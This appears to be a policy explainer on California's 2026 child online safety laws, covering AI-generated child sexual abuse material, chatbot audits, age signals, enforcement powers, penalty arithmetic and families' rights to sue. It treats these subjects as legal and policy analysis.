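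The figure shows that large companies can remove young users' accounts quickly. It does not measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age, or whether those who stayed off were happier. Australian children can also still watch public videos without logging in, sometimes with recommendations and autoplay, which AB 1709 would probably not allow. If California's platforms keep their younger users and give them plainer feeds, Australia's results will be of little use in predicting how those teenagers fare.

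## What changes for AI-generated child sexual abuse material?

Two bills in the package cover child sexual abuse material, including images made or altered with AI. AB 1946, by Assemblymembers Wicks and Krell, gives social media platforms 48 hours to block material that a user reports. SB 1276, by Senator Rubio, makes it a crime to knowingly stream or view such material. It also requires professionals who must report child abuse, such as teachers and doctors, to report AI-generated images. Both bills received their chapter numbers on September 10, 2026, the day of the signing ceremony, and take effect on January 1, 2027, because neither sets its own start date.

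### The law before 2026

California made AI-generated child sexual abuse material a crime in 2024. AB 1831 added it to the state's bans on sexual imagery of minors, according to LegiPlex's *AB 1831* (2024). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that receives US companies' reports of such material, supported the bill because it filled gaps in state law, according to the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman's *California Criminalizes AI-Enabled Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The industry group TechNet also supported it. The American Civil Liberties Union's California branch opposed it unless lawmakers amended it, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 1831 (Berman)*.

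Another 2024 law, SB 1381, extended the separate crime of "sexual exploitation of a child" to AI-generated material. That crime covers people who knowingly make, copy or exchange the imagery.

AB 1394, a 2023 law that took effect in 2025, required platforms to let users report child sexual abuse material, but only users who appeared in it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1946 (Wicks)* (2026), platforms normally had 30 days to act, or 60 if circumstances beyond their control delayed them. A 2025 bill to strengthen the law, AB 1137, failed.

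AB 621 of 2025 deals with sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. It lets victims seek up to $250,000 from third parties who knowingly help distribute them, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). A company whose general image model someone misused would be harder to sue than a website that knowingly spreads deepfakes, because the victim would have to show that the company knowingly helped distribute the images.

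| Law | Person who makes or shares the image | Platform that hosts it | Company whose model produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1831 and SB 1381 (2024) | Commits a crime | No specific duties | No specific duties |
| AB 1394 (2023), as amended by AB 1946 | Not covered | Must take reports, block material and reply to the reporter | Not covered, unless it also runs a social media platform |
| AB 621 (2025) | Victims can sue | Liable if it knowingly helps distribution | Liable if it knowingly helps distribution |
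| SB 1276 (2026) | Commits a crime, as do people who knowingly view the image | No specific duties | No specific duties |

SB 1119 partly fills the gap in the last column. Its list of prohibited outputs includes abuse material, but it applies only when the user is a child. None of these laws sets a similar duty when the user is an adult, although adults are more likely to seek out such material.

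### From report to removal

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a girl reports a fake nude image of her 15-year-old friend that a classmate has posted. AB 1394 gave her no right to report it because she is not in the picture. The chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1946* (2026) sets out what happens now and the new deadlines.

1. The platform must offer a conspicuous way to report, without manipulative design. Any user who lives in California can use it, including for private messages that are not end-to-end encrypted (readable only by the sender and recipient).
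2. A human must review the report, unless the image matches the digital fingerprint, or "hash," of known abuse material or the platform has already blocked it.
3. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the platform must permanently block the image if it has a reasonable basis to believe that the image is abuse material and the report contains enough information to find it.
4. The platform must make reasonable efforts to block other copies. The law sets no deadline for this.
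5. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, the platform must tell the girl in writing what it has done, including whether a human has reviewed her report.
6. By the following Monday, it must send her a final decision.

If circumstances beyond its control delay the platform, it has ten days to complete these steps and must notify her of the delay.

Human review is especially important for AI-generated images because a hash identifies only material that someone has already catalogued, so a newly made image will not match anything. The final text of the bill requires platforms only to disclose whether they ran a hash check, while an earlier version required them to run one on every report.

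The duty to block copies covers "the same reported material," so if the classmate posts a different fake image of the same girl, someone will probably have to report that one too.

The platform does not have to notify the girl in the picture. She can sue over a violation even though she did not make the report, but she might never learn that the image existed. A general duty to notify victims would be hard to carry out, since a platform often does not know who they are and would have to identify them from the images.

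The statute defines blocking as making material no longer "publicly viewable," which lets a platform keep a copy for the police. This definition fits private messages poorly because they were never public, so platforms may dispute what they have to do about them. The law exempts end-to-end encrypted messaging and services run by tax-exempt charities.

Under AB 1394, only victims could sue. AB 1946 also lets public prosecutors seek up to $250,000 for each day that a platform fails to provide a working reporting tool or block material.

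AB 1946 also changes when platforms are liable for knowingly facilitating commercial sexual exploitation, such as child trafficking. Courts must award between $1 million and $4 million for each act. AB 1394 treated a platform as knowing about the exploitation only after users had reported material for four consecutive months. Under AB 1946, a single report can be enough if the material is in fact abuse material and first appeared on the platform after January 1, 2025. The victim must still show that the platform's design was a substantial factor in the exploitation. Platforms can avoid liability by conducting regular audits and fixing problems promptly, but they must now send those audits to the Attorney General.

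The bill's sponsor argued that platforms had made reporting too difficult. In a letter supporting the bill, the Children's Advocacy Institute (2026) cited testimony from Meta's former head of safety and well-being that the company had deliberately made its reporting process complicated. The institute claims that 99% of people who tried to report sexual exploitation never finished, but the testimony it quotes is that only 1% of people who had bad experiences of any kind on Instagram completed a report. Many of the others may never have tried, and their experiences need not have involved abuse material. The testimony is still a good reason to require a simple reporting tool, though the failure rate for reports of abuse material remains unknown.

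The California Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition by its June hearing, although technology trade groups had expressed concerns.

### How AB 1946 differs from the Take It Down Act

The 48-hour deadline comes from the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of adults without their consent, or of minors with intent to humiliate them or gratify sexual desire. The act covers real images and deepfakes. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces this duty.

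Only the person in the image, or someone authorized to act for them, can make a federal removal request. AB 1946 lets any user in California report abuse material and adds human review, written replies and state enforcement. It also covers some images that show no real child, while the federal removal duty applies only to images of an identifiable person. The federal act is more useful for adult victims, since AB 1946 protects only minors.

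NCMEC's Take It Down service is separate from the act of the same name. It gives participating platforms hashes of known images so they can find and remove copies. AB 1946 keeps a lower cap on damages for platforms that use the service and meet several other conditions.

### Viewers and mandatory reporters

SB 1276's main change to criminal law is to add downloading, streaming and accessing abuse material to the crime of sexual exploitation of a child. *SB 1276 (Rubio)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) explains that livestreams often leave no recording, so police may have little evidence that a viewer copied or kept anything. A first offense carries up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both. Lawmakers also added a requirement that the defendant know the material shows a minor.

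California's law on reporting child abuse now includes digitally altered and AI-generated matter in its definition of sexual exploitation, and the sexual conduct shown no longer has to be "obscene." The law requires nearly 50 categories of people to report abuse, including teachers, doctors and athletic coaches. A coach who learns that a player has made a fake sexual image of a teammate will therefore have to report it.

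A child who only views such material does not commit the crime, but one who makes or shares it can. The reporting law does not include this exception for viewers, so a teacher may have to report a student who has committed no crime.

### Images that show no real child

The Supreme Court ruled in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that states may ban sexual imagery of children even if it is not obscene, largely because producing it involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show minors. The Court reasoned that computer-generated images made without real children recorded no crime and that making them created no victims. The government argued that the images could encourage people to abuse children, but the Court found that link too indirect.

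*Ashcroft* still left states considerable room to regulate. Obscene material has no First Amendment protection, even if the people in it are fictional. California's test for obscenity asks whether a work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Court also did not rule on altered images of real, identifiable children, who can be harmed even if they were never in front of a camera.

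AB 1946 largely follows these distinctions.

| Type of image | Does AB 1946 cover it? | How strong is the constitutional case for restricting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of a real, recognizable child | Yes, including nudity without sexual conduct | Strong, because a real child is affected |
| Lifelike image of sexual conduct by a child who does not exist | Yes, through the federal definition of child pornography | Less certain, unless the image is obscene |
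| Drawing or cartoon of a fictional child | Only if it is obscene | Strong if it is obscene |

Earlier versions of the bill covered intimate images of an identifiable person who "reasonably appears to be" a minor. Lawmakers removed those words, which resembled the language the Court rejected in *Ashcroft*.

The final definition may still cover too much. It includes nudity of any identifiable minor, even if the image is not sexual. Read literally, it could apply to a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath. A platform facing daily penalties would have good reason to block such a photo if someone reported it.

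SB 1276 may conflict with *Ashcroft*. The crime covers AI-generated matter that "depicts a person under 18" and does not require prosecutors to prove obscenity, so the law conflicts with that ruling if the phrase includes children who do not exist. A court could avoid the problem by limiting the crime to images of real children. Other sections of the criminal code support this reading because they refer separately to AI images of "what appears to be" a minor and require those images to be obscene. Prosecutors could reply that lawmakers would probably not have mentioned AI-generated matter if they wanted to exclude images of invented children.

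The new ban on viewing could also be challenged under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The Court later declined to extend that protection to sexual imagery of real children, but someone who privately viewed an image of a fictional child could still invoke it.

Supporters of broader bans argue that AI has weakened the reasoning in *Ashcroft*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that training image models on pictures of real people victimizes those people. This argument is strong if the training data included images of actual abuse, but much weaker if it included only ordinary photographs. The committee also suggested that AI-generated material may lead viewers to abuse children in person. It cited a 2021 study of dark-web users, which is weak evidence about the effects of today's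 image generators because it predates them.

### What the figures count

NCMEC received more than 67,000 reports involving AI-generated abuse material in 2024, and 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025. Most of the increase came from Amazon's AI services, which submitted more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after finding possible abuse material in data for training AI models. Amazon's reports contained no information that could help police find an offender or a victim.

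In 2025, more than 182,000 reports concerned people who possessed AI-generated abuse material, or who made it or tried to. This is a better measure of offending, but it is a count of reports, not of images or children. Since 2023, NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated material and classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material. The true number of victims is probably far higher, since many children in such images are never identified.

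The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its totals are smaller than NCMEC's because its own analysts examine and confirm each item. The totals also depend on where the analysts look.

### The legal risk of testing models

A company cannot test whether its model can produce abuse material by prompting it to do so without legal risk. If the model produced such an image, the company would have created illegal material, even though it ran the test to make the model safer.

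California's package does not clearly protect companies and researchers from prosecution when they test whether an AI model can produce this material. The crime in SB 1276 has an exemption for "legitimate medical, scientific, or educational activities," according to the chaptered text published by CalMatters, but the statute does not define them. A university study might qualify more easily than a company's routine product testing. AB 1946 has no rule on testing, and a state exemption would not prevent federal prosecution.

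SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to take reasonable measures to prevent an output that they cannot test for without legal risk. They can search their training data for known abuse material, as Amazon did, but a clean dataset does not prove that a model is safe. California could define its exemption more clearly, but only Congress could remove the risk under federal law.

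## Which public body enforces each duty, and where are the gaps?

The Attorney General can enforce most of the laws in the package, and local prosecutors can also enforce several of them. The ban on AI toys names no public enforcer. It is in the same chapter of the code as SB 243, the 2025 chatbot law, which doesn't name one either.

| Duty | Statute | Public enforcer | Maximum penalty | Who receives reports | Enforceable from |
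|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect children who use companion chatbots | SB 1119 | Attorney General and certain local prosecutors | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Attorney General (audit summaries) | January 1, 2027, for age checks; July 1, 2027, for the main safeguards; January 1, 2029, for audits |
| Keep a suicide protocol for chatbot users of all ages | SB 243 | None named | None | Office of Suicide Prevention | January 1, 2026; reports from July 1, 2027 |
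| Do not make or sell AI toys | SB 867 | None named | None | Nobody | January 1, 2027 |
| Request and send age signals | Digital Age Assurance Act | Attorney General only | $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation, $7,500 if intentional | Nobody | January 1, 2027 |
| Keep addictive features from users under 16 | AB 1709 | Attorney General and local prosecutors | $25,000 per affected minor if negligent, $50,000 if knowing | Nobody | January 1, 2027 |
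| Protect children's data and prevent certain harms | AB 2246 | Attorney General and public prosecutors | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional | Nobody | January 1, 2027 |
| Take reports of child sexual abuse material and block it | AB 1946 | Public prosecutors | $250,000 per day | Attorney General (audits that platforms use as a defense) | January 1, 2027 |

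The chaptered text of SB 1119 sets penalties of $5,000 and $15,000 per affected child for each violation. Orrick's tracker lists the same amounts per violation, which greatly understates the total when one fault affects thousands of children.

Two other bills in the package are enforced differently. SB 1276 creates a crime, so district attorneys prosecute violations. AB 2 makes platforms liable to injured children for damages.

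### The Attorney General and local prosecutors

The Attorney General, who runs the California Department of Justice, has the widest powers. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Digital Age Assurance Act and the warning-label law, AB 56. Under SB 1119, the Attorney General can also seek an injunction, a court order requiring a company to change its chatbot. Local prosecutors can seek penalties, legal fees and "any other relief the court deems proper," but the statute reserves injunctions for the Attorney General. Orrick's summary wrongly implies that every prosecutor can obtain one.

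SB 1119 gives enforcement powers to the prosecutors who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, California's broad statute against unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. According to a summary of legislation on the City of Santa Clara's website, they include the Attorney General, district attorneys, the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, and the county counsels of counties that contain such a city. Other city attorneys and county counsels need the district attorney's agreement. The city attorney of Los Angeles could therefore sue a chatbot company without that agreement.

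AB 1709 refers to "a local public prosecutor" and AB 2246 to "a public prosecutor," without defining either term. A platform could dispute whether a particular city attorney qualifies.

Sharing enforcement helps the state because district attorneys can bring cases that the Attorney General has no time for. SB 1119 also lets local offices keep the penalties they win, which gives them a financial reason to sue.

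AB 2246 is considerably easier to enforce than the 2022 design code it replaces. Only the Attorney General could enforce the old act, and companies had 90 days after notice to fix a violation, according to the law firm Ifrah Law. The new law has no such grace period.

AB 1709 has the highest penalties per child but does not mention injunctions. A prosecutor who wanted a court to order a platform to switch off a feed would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law.

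### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 1709 creates an e-Safety Advisory Commission with no enforcement power. The final text in GovBuddy calls it "purely advisory," and no state agency has to follow its advice. The Department of Justice houses the commission for administrative purposes. A page from the Office of Assemblymember Lowenthal, however, describes the commission as responsible for "implementing and enforcing California internet safety law."

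The commission has seven unpaid members. The governor appoints four, and the leaders of the two legislative houses and the attorney general appoint one each. Members must have expertise in areas such as pediatrics, child psychology or platform design, and at least one must have worked on LGBTQ+ civil rights or state policy on LGBTQ+ youth.

They can advise the state on the accuracy of age checks, on harmful design features and on the Attorney General's rules under AB 1709. They can also study whether age limits affect some groups of young people more than others.

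The commission must report to the legislature and the governor by January 1 each year. Since the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the first useful report will probably come a year later. The statute sets no deadline for appointing members and does not require companies to give the commission data. The commission will therefore depend on public information and voluntary cooperation, unless the Attorney General shares what the department learns.

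### The Office of Suicide Prevention

From July 1, 2027, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires chatbot operators to report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's Department of Public Health. Operators must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal users and preventing harmful replies. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office must publish the data on its website.

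These will be the first regular public figures on chatbots and suicide risk in California, but they will be hard to interpret, because a high number of referrals could mean either that a service has many distressed users or that it detects distress well. The law does not require separate figures on children. According to a cost analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier draft also required operators to count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Lawmakers dropped that requirement, although the count would have revealed more about the product.

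The Office of Suicide Prevention has no power under SB 243 to investigate operators or penalize those that fail to report. A user could sue only after suffering an injury, which a missing report probably would not cause. The Attorney General or a local prosecutor could probably treat the failure as an unlawful business practice, but the office would first have to notice who had not reported, and SB 243 does not provide a list of operators to check against.

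### The privacy agency

The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, does not enforce the new laws themselves. It implements and enforces the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 2273*, 2022). AB 2246 uses that act's definitions but is in a separate part of the Civil Code, and the Attorney General and public prosecutors enforce it.

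CalPrivacy can still act when the same conduct violates both laws. For example, the general privacy law already prohibits companies from selling a user's data without permission if they know the user is under 16. A chatbot company that did so could face enforcement by both CalPrivacy and a prosecutor.

The age signal may allow the agency to seek higher penalties. According to Orrick, the maximum penalty under the general privacy law rises to $7,500 per violation when a company has actual knowledge that the consumer is under 16. A developer that receives a child's age signal is legally considered to have that knowledge.

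### Can prosecutors enforce the toy ban?

SB 867 does not specify who enforces its ban on AI toys. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the ban uses SB 243's remedy, a private suit by someone who has suffered an "injury in fact." This remedy works poorly for a law intended to prevent the toys from being sold, because no one can sue until they have been injured.

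Prosecutors can very probably fill this gap through the Unfair Competition Law, which allows them to sue a business for violating almost any other law. They can seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. Unlike private plaintiffs, they do not have to show that anyone lost money or property. If a court counted each sale as a violation, a shop that sold 400 banned toys could owe $1 million.

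The SB 243 chapter states that its remedies are cumulative, meaning that they add to those in other laws. This would weaken an argument that a toy company might make, that the legislature chose private suits as the only remedy. Orrick describes the chapter as "enforceable only through private right of action," which is accurate for the remedies in the chapter itself. SB 1119, by comparison, expressly prevents private plaintiffs from using its violations as the basis for a suit under the Unfair Competition Law. The legislature evidently knew how to limit that law and placed no such limit in the toy ban.

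The Unfair Competition Law covers only business practices, so it probably would not apply to a parent who resells one toy online. It also does not make selling an AI toy a crime. In the official summary of SB 867, published by GovBuddy, the legislature's lawyers noted that selling a toy contaminated with a toxic substance is a misdemeanor, but the bill creates no equivalent offense for AI toys.

No agency has to inspect toys for chatbots. SB 867 does not require makers to register, test or label their products, and it gives no department money to buy samples. Prosecutors will therefore depend on parents, competitors and groups such as PIRG to find violations. That could work well for popular toys on large websites, as the removals from Amazon in late 2026 suggest, but it will work less well for small overseas sellers that can relist a product under another name and may have no assets in California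 for a court to reach.

### Who sees the chatbot audits?

SB 1119's main safeguards take effect 18 months before the first independent audits are due on January 1, 2029. A company that launches its first chatbot after that date must get an audit before the launch. Operators must also get one before releasing a major update if their own risk assessment shows that the update increases the risk to children.

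The auditor delivers the full report to the operator, which must send the Attorney General a summary within 30 business days and publish a shorter one on its website within 90 days. If an auditor delivered a report on the deadline, the Attorney General might not receive the summary until mid-February 2029, and the public might not see the shorter one until about the start of April.

The operator, not the auditor, submits the summary to the Attorney General. One of the operator's officers must confirm that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The summary must include any material failures to comply that the auditor found, which should give the state a reason to investigate. The Attorney General can obtain the full report "for cause," a term the statute does not define. The operator may redact trade secrets and private information but must explain what it withheld. The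 report remains confidential, but the Attorney General can use it in an enforcement case.

SB 1119 gives local prosecutors no right to either the full report or the summary sent to the Attorney General. They can read the short public version and use their ordinary powers to seek more. This is odd, since the law relies on them to enforce it.

Earlier drafts in CalMatters' legislative database required auditors to send every audit report to the Attorney General, who would have published an annual report starting in 2028. According to an April cost analysis by the California Legislature, the annual report would have included compliance rates, common failures and emerging risks to children. Qualified researchers could also have studied anonymized audit data. Lawmakers removed these provisions before passage, which partly met companies' concerns about confidentiality but left outsiders with little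 evidence for comparing chatbots.

The audits are also narrow. An auditor must describe the company's policies and internal controls and document how the company tested its protections, but the law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot. A report could therefore show that a company followed its procedures without showing how often its chatbot gives children dangerous replies.

The exemption until 2032 for operators with annual revenue below $500 million could cover a companion app with many teenage users and poor safeguards. Until then, prosecutors would have to rely on complaints, lawsuits and their own investigations to find problems at such companies.

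SB 1119 requires the Attorney General to set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots by January 1, 2028. Operators must have their own system for reports about children's safety by July 1, 2027, but they do not have to forward those reports to the state.

### Where will the auditors come from?

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit rules. One takes effect only if AB 1405, the auditor registry law, is not in force by January 1, 2027. Newsom has signed AB 1405, so the other version should apply.

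The version that should lapse would require auditors to be competent, follow professional standards and have no financial interest in the company they audit. Companies could not make an auditor's pay depend on the result. The lead auditor would have to certify the findings under penalty of perjury.

The version that should apply omits all of this, although it still requires an independent third party. Lawmakers presumably expected AB 1405 to govern auditors' conduct. SB 1119's official summary still mentions the certification under penalty of perjury, but with AB 1405 in force, that requirement would have to come from AB 1405 or another law.

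The registry should help operators find auditors and the state identify who conducted an audit. SB 813 could increase the number of auditors if the risk-assessment organizations it covers also take on child-safety work. However, SB 1119 does not mention SB 813, so approval under SB 813 would not automatically qualify an organization to perform these audits.

Companies have until 2029 to find auditors, which gives the profession some time to develop. Auditors will need to know child psychology, privacy and AI, an unusual combination. SB 1119 makes no exception for an operator that cannot find a suitable auditor, but it allows one audit to cover several comparable chatbots. A company can also reuse an audit done under another law if the scope is substantially similar.

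### Rules that remain unwritten

Of the laws governing platforms' feeds and chatbots, only SB 976 requires the Attorney General to write rules on age checks. Platforms may have to start checking ages before those rules are final. A platform that used a plausible method in good faith could then argue that it was not negligent, because the state had not yet defined what was reasonable.

AB 1709 and AB 2246 allow the Attorney General to adopt regulations but set no deadline, and both laws can operate without them.

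Neither SB 1119 nor the Digital Age Assurance Act gives any agency the power to write rules, so the courts will have to interpret terms in SB 1119 such as "reasonable measures" and "excessive praise." Companies and prosecutors may have to wait years for a ruling on what these terms require, especially if most cases settle.

### False ages and missing evidence

The Attorney General can penalize an operating system provider that fails to ask for a user's age or send an age signal, but if someone enters a false birthdate, the signal can be wrong even though no company broke the law.

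The amended act, reproduced by GovBuddy, does not require anyone to measure how many signals are wrong, conduct audits, or report to the state, so the Attorney General will have little information about whether the system works.

False ages also make penalties harder to calculate. Under most of these laws, the maximum penalty depends on the number of affected children, which a prosecutor has to prove. If a 12-year-old's phone signals that the user is an adult, the company's records will probably list the child as an adult, so children who avoid the protections this way are less likely to count toward a penalty.

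The draft rules for SB 976 would require platforms to publish error rates, which a prosecutor could use to argue that a platform must have known it was serving many children. However, the error rates would not identify the children, and they would not cover a service that relied entirely on the device signal.

### What a failure affecting 10,000 children could cost

Suppose a chatbot company releases a faulty update that stops its app from requesting age signals, so 10,000 children receive the adult version. A court finds the company negligent under both the Digital Age Assurance Act and SB 1119 because it should have caught the error in testing.

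The table assumes one violation of each law per child. It compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of a company at SB 1119's $500 million audit threshold and with Meta's 2025 revenue of about $201 billion.

| Statute | Calculation | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of Meta's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Age Assurance Act | 10,000 × $2,500 | $25 million | 5% | 0.012% |
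| SB 1119 | 10,000 × $5,000 | $50 million | 10% | 0.025% |
| Both | | $75 million | 15% | 0.037% |

Meta earns $75 million in a little over three hours, while the smaller company would lose almost two months' revenue. Only the Attorney General could seek the full amount, because local prosecutors cannot enforce the Digital Age Assurance Act. A court might award much less, or decide not to punish the same mistake twice.

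The total could be higher if the company broke several duties. If each child also received manipulative advertising because of a separate negligent decision, a prosecutor could argue that this was another violation per child, adding as much as $50 million under SB 1119. The rates would triple for intentional violations.

AB 1709's penalties are much larger. A platform that negligently gave 10,000 users under 16 an addictive feed could owe up to $250 million, but that is only about 0.12% of Meta's annual revenue. For a company of that size, the number of children affected matters more than the penalty per child. If the same failure affected a million minors, the maximum would be $25 billion.

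AB 1709 requires the court to consider a platform's size and good faith, how serious the violation was, and how long it lasted, while SB 1119 lists no such factors. For large companies, the cost of changing a product and the publicity of a lawsuit may well matter more than a penalty for a brief mistake. But a small company could face a penalty that threatens its survival.

### Money and staff

The state has given prosecutors new powers without guaranteeing them money. SB 1119, AB 1709, AB 1856 and SB 867 set aside no public money to carry them out, though the legislature can still fund enforcement through the annual budget.

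The available cost estimates are rough, and most are for earlier drafts of the bills. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated that enforcing AB 2246 would cost the Department of Justice at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The committee expected little or no cost if the department chose not to enforce the law. The California Legislature's cost analysis of AB 1709 projected significant continuing expenses for rulemaking, enforcement and commission staff.

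The Department of Justice expected to need about $500,000 or less for AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, but could not absorb even that amount without additional funding, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The 2026 package gives the same department several new laws to enforce.

The legislature expected the Department of Public Health to absorb the minor cost of SB 243's reports. But for the toy ban, the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned of potentially significant costs to the courts from private suits. That is consistent with a law that assigns no inspections to any agency.

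A few hundred thousand dollars could pay for a small team to review complaints and audit summaries, but not for much litigation against a company that could hire several law firms. The department must also defend the laws in court, which requires some of the same expertise. Senator Jerry McNerney proposed an AI-focused team at the department in SB 69 and told an Assembly committee that California "must develop the legal expertise to keep up with AI," according to a CalMatters transcript.

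Penalties could eventually cover some of the costs. Money the Attorney General wins under SB 1119 goes into a special fund for law enforcement, and money won under AB 2246 goes into the state's Consumer Privacy Fund to offset the department's costs. But the department has to pay for an investigation long before it wins anything. The state may also have little extra money to provide, since its Legislative Analyst's Office has warned of deficits of around $35 billion a year from the 2027–28 fiscal year.

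### The enforcement record

California has enforced child-safety and privacy laws against large and small companies, mostly through settlements. The largest recent example is Meta's August 2026 agreement with a coalition of states. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) put it at $18 billion, while CalMatters reported up to $17 billion. KALW also reported that Meta agreed to changes similar to those in AB 1709.

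That case shows that state prosecutors can change a platform's design without a law aimed at addictive feeds. But the states took almost three years to reach a settlement after suing in October 2023, and they shared the work among many offices. A California prosecutor acting alone against a company of Meta's size would have far fewer resources.

In June 2024, Attorney General Rob Bonta and the Los Angeles City Attorney announced a $500,000 settlement with Tilting Point Media over a SpongeBob game that collected and shared children's data without parental consent. The case is a useful model for enforcing the new laws because state and local prosecutors worked together, but the payment was small enough that a large company could treat it as an ordinary business expense.

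In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, also sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images, including images of children. Chiu relied partly on the Unfair Competition Law, so the suit is the closest precedent for how a local prosecutor might enforce the toy ban. Some of the operators were overseas, as many toy sellers are, and overseas defendants can be difficult to reach.

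In January 2026, Bonta opened an investigation into xAI over sexualized images of women and children made with its chatbot, Grok. Two days later, he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop. This suggests that the Attorney General can act quickly when a problem is public and the evidence is easy to see. Most violations of SB 1119 would be harder to spot because they would occur in private conversations.

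According to ArcaMax, AB 621 of 2025 raised the maximum liability for AI developers who knowingly create nonconsensual sexual deepfakes from $30,000 to $50,000, and from $150,000 to $250,000 if the conduct is malicious.

### New terms in January 2027

Governor Newsom leaves office on January 4, 2027, three days after most of the laws take effect. The Attorney General's next four-year term begins the same day. The duties under the laws will not change, but the new officials will decide how actively the state enforces them.

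The next governor will propose the Department of Justice's budget and control four of the seven seats on the e-Safety Advisory Commission. The new governor could replace anyone Newsom appoints to those seats in his last three days, because whoever holds the power to appoint members can also remove them. The Attorney General will have more direct influence, by choosing which companies to investigate and whether to write the optional rules under AB 1709 and AB 2246. If the Attorney General gave these laws a low priority, local prosecutors could still enforce most of them, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties under the Digital Age Assurance Act.

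## When can a child or parent sue?

A child injured by a chatbot can sue its operator under SB 243 or SB 1119. A child injured by a large social media platform can claim extra damages under AB 2. Families can also sue under ordinary negligence law, which requires companies to take reasonable care not to injure people.

### What each law offers

| Law | Who can sue | Harm required | Money | Attorney's fees |
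|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (chatbots) and SB 867 (toys) | Anyone whom a violation injures, including adults | "Injury in fact" | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes |
| SB 1119 | A child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Actual harm, with minimum thresholds for financial and emotional harm | Actual damages | Yes |
| AB 2 | A child whom a large platform negligently injures | Injury | $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times actual damages, whichever is greater | No |
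| AB 1946 | A person shown as a minor in abuse material that a platform mishandled | None beyond the violation | Actual damages plus up to $250,000 per violation | Yes |

SB 243 is the easiest of these laws to sue under for a small injury. It requires an "injury in fact," which the California Legislature did not define. Courts generally use the phrase for a concrete, personal injury, not just a breach of the rules. Someone who shows such an injury gets at least $1,000 per violation without proving a larger loss.

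From 2027, families will be able to sue over fewer duties under SB 243, because SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special protections for minors. A family might still sue over a break reminder that a chatbot failed to give in 2026, but the company could argue that the claim ended when the duty was repealed. California courts have often held that a right created only by statute ends when lawmakers repeal it, unless they preserve existing claims, and SB 1119 has no clause preserving them.

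The chaptered text of SB 1119 allows private suits only over the crisis protocol, protective features such as usage reminders, the default settings, the notices that a chatbot is AI, and the measures against prohibited outputs. A child cannot use it to sue over age checks, risk assessments, the sale of data, a missing audit or the general advertising rules, but can sue if an operator fails to take reasonable measures to keep its chatbot from facilitating unlawful advertising during a chat. Orrick's summary omits this limit on private suits. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress," but physical injury has no threshold. These duties begin on July 1, 2027, so the law does not cover earlier injuries.

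AB 2 increases what a child can recover after winning a negligence case, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2026). It does not create a new kind of lawsuit. The final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2* (2026), applies to social media platforms with annual revenue above $100 million. It caps the flat per-violation amount at $1 million, which would take 200 violations to reach. Triple damages have no cap and exceed $1 million once a child's actual damages pass about $333,000.

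The statute does not explain how to count violations. A family's lawyer might count every harmful recommendation, while the platform might say it made one negligent design decision. As in other negligence cases, the platform can argue that it took reasonable care, that it did not cause the injury, or that the child was partly at fault, which reduces the award. It may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. AB 2 does not apply to cases pending on or before January 1, 2027, and it expires in 2035.

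AB 1946, as chaptered, lowers the $250,000 maximum to $125,000 if the platform permanently blocks the reported image before the victim files suit.

### Laws that only prosecutors can enforce

Families cannot sue under AB 1709 or the Digital Age Assurance Act. AB 2246, as CalMatters reproduces it, goes further and rules out a private right of action "under this chapter or any other law."

In a California negligence case, a plaintiff can often use the breach of a safety statute to show that the defendant was careless. The wording of AB 2246 appears to prevent this, but AB 1709 has no similar wording. A 14-year-old harmed by compulsive use of a video app might therefore sue for negligence, cite AB 1709 as the standard of care, and ask for triple damages under AB 2. The platform would argue that the suit is an indirect form of private enforcement.

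### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a child or parent must prove that the company owed the child a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage the law recognizes. SB 243 and SB 1119 make duty and breach easier to prove because they spell out what an operator has to do, but the child or parent must still prove causation.

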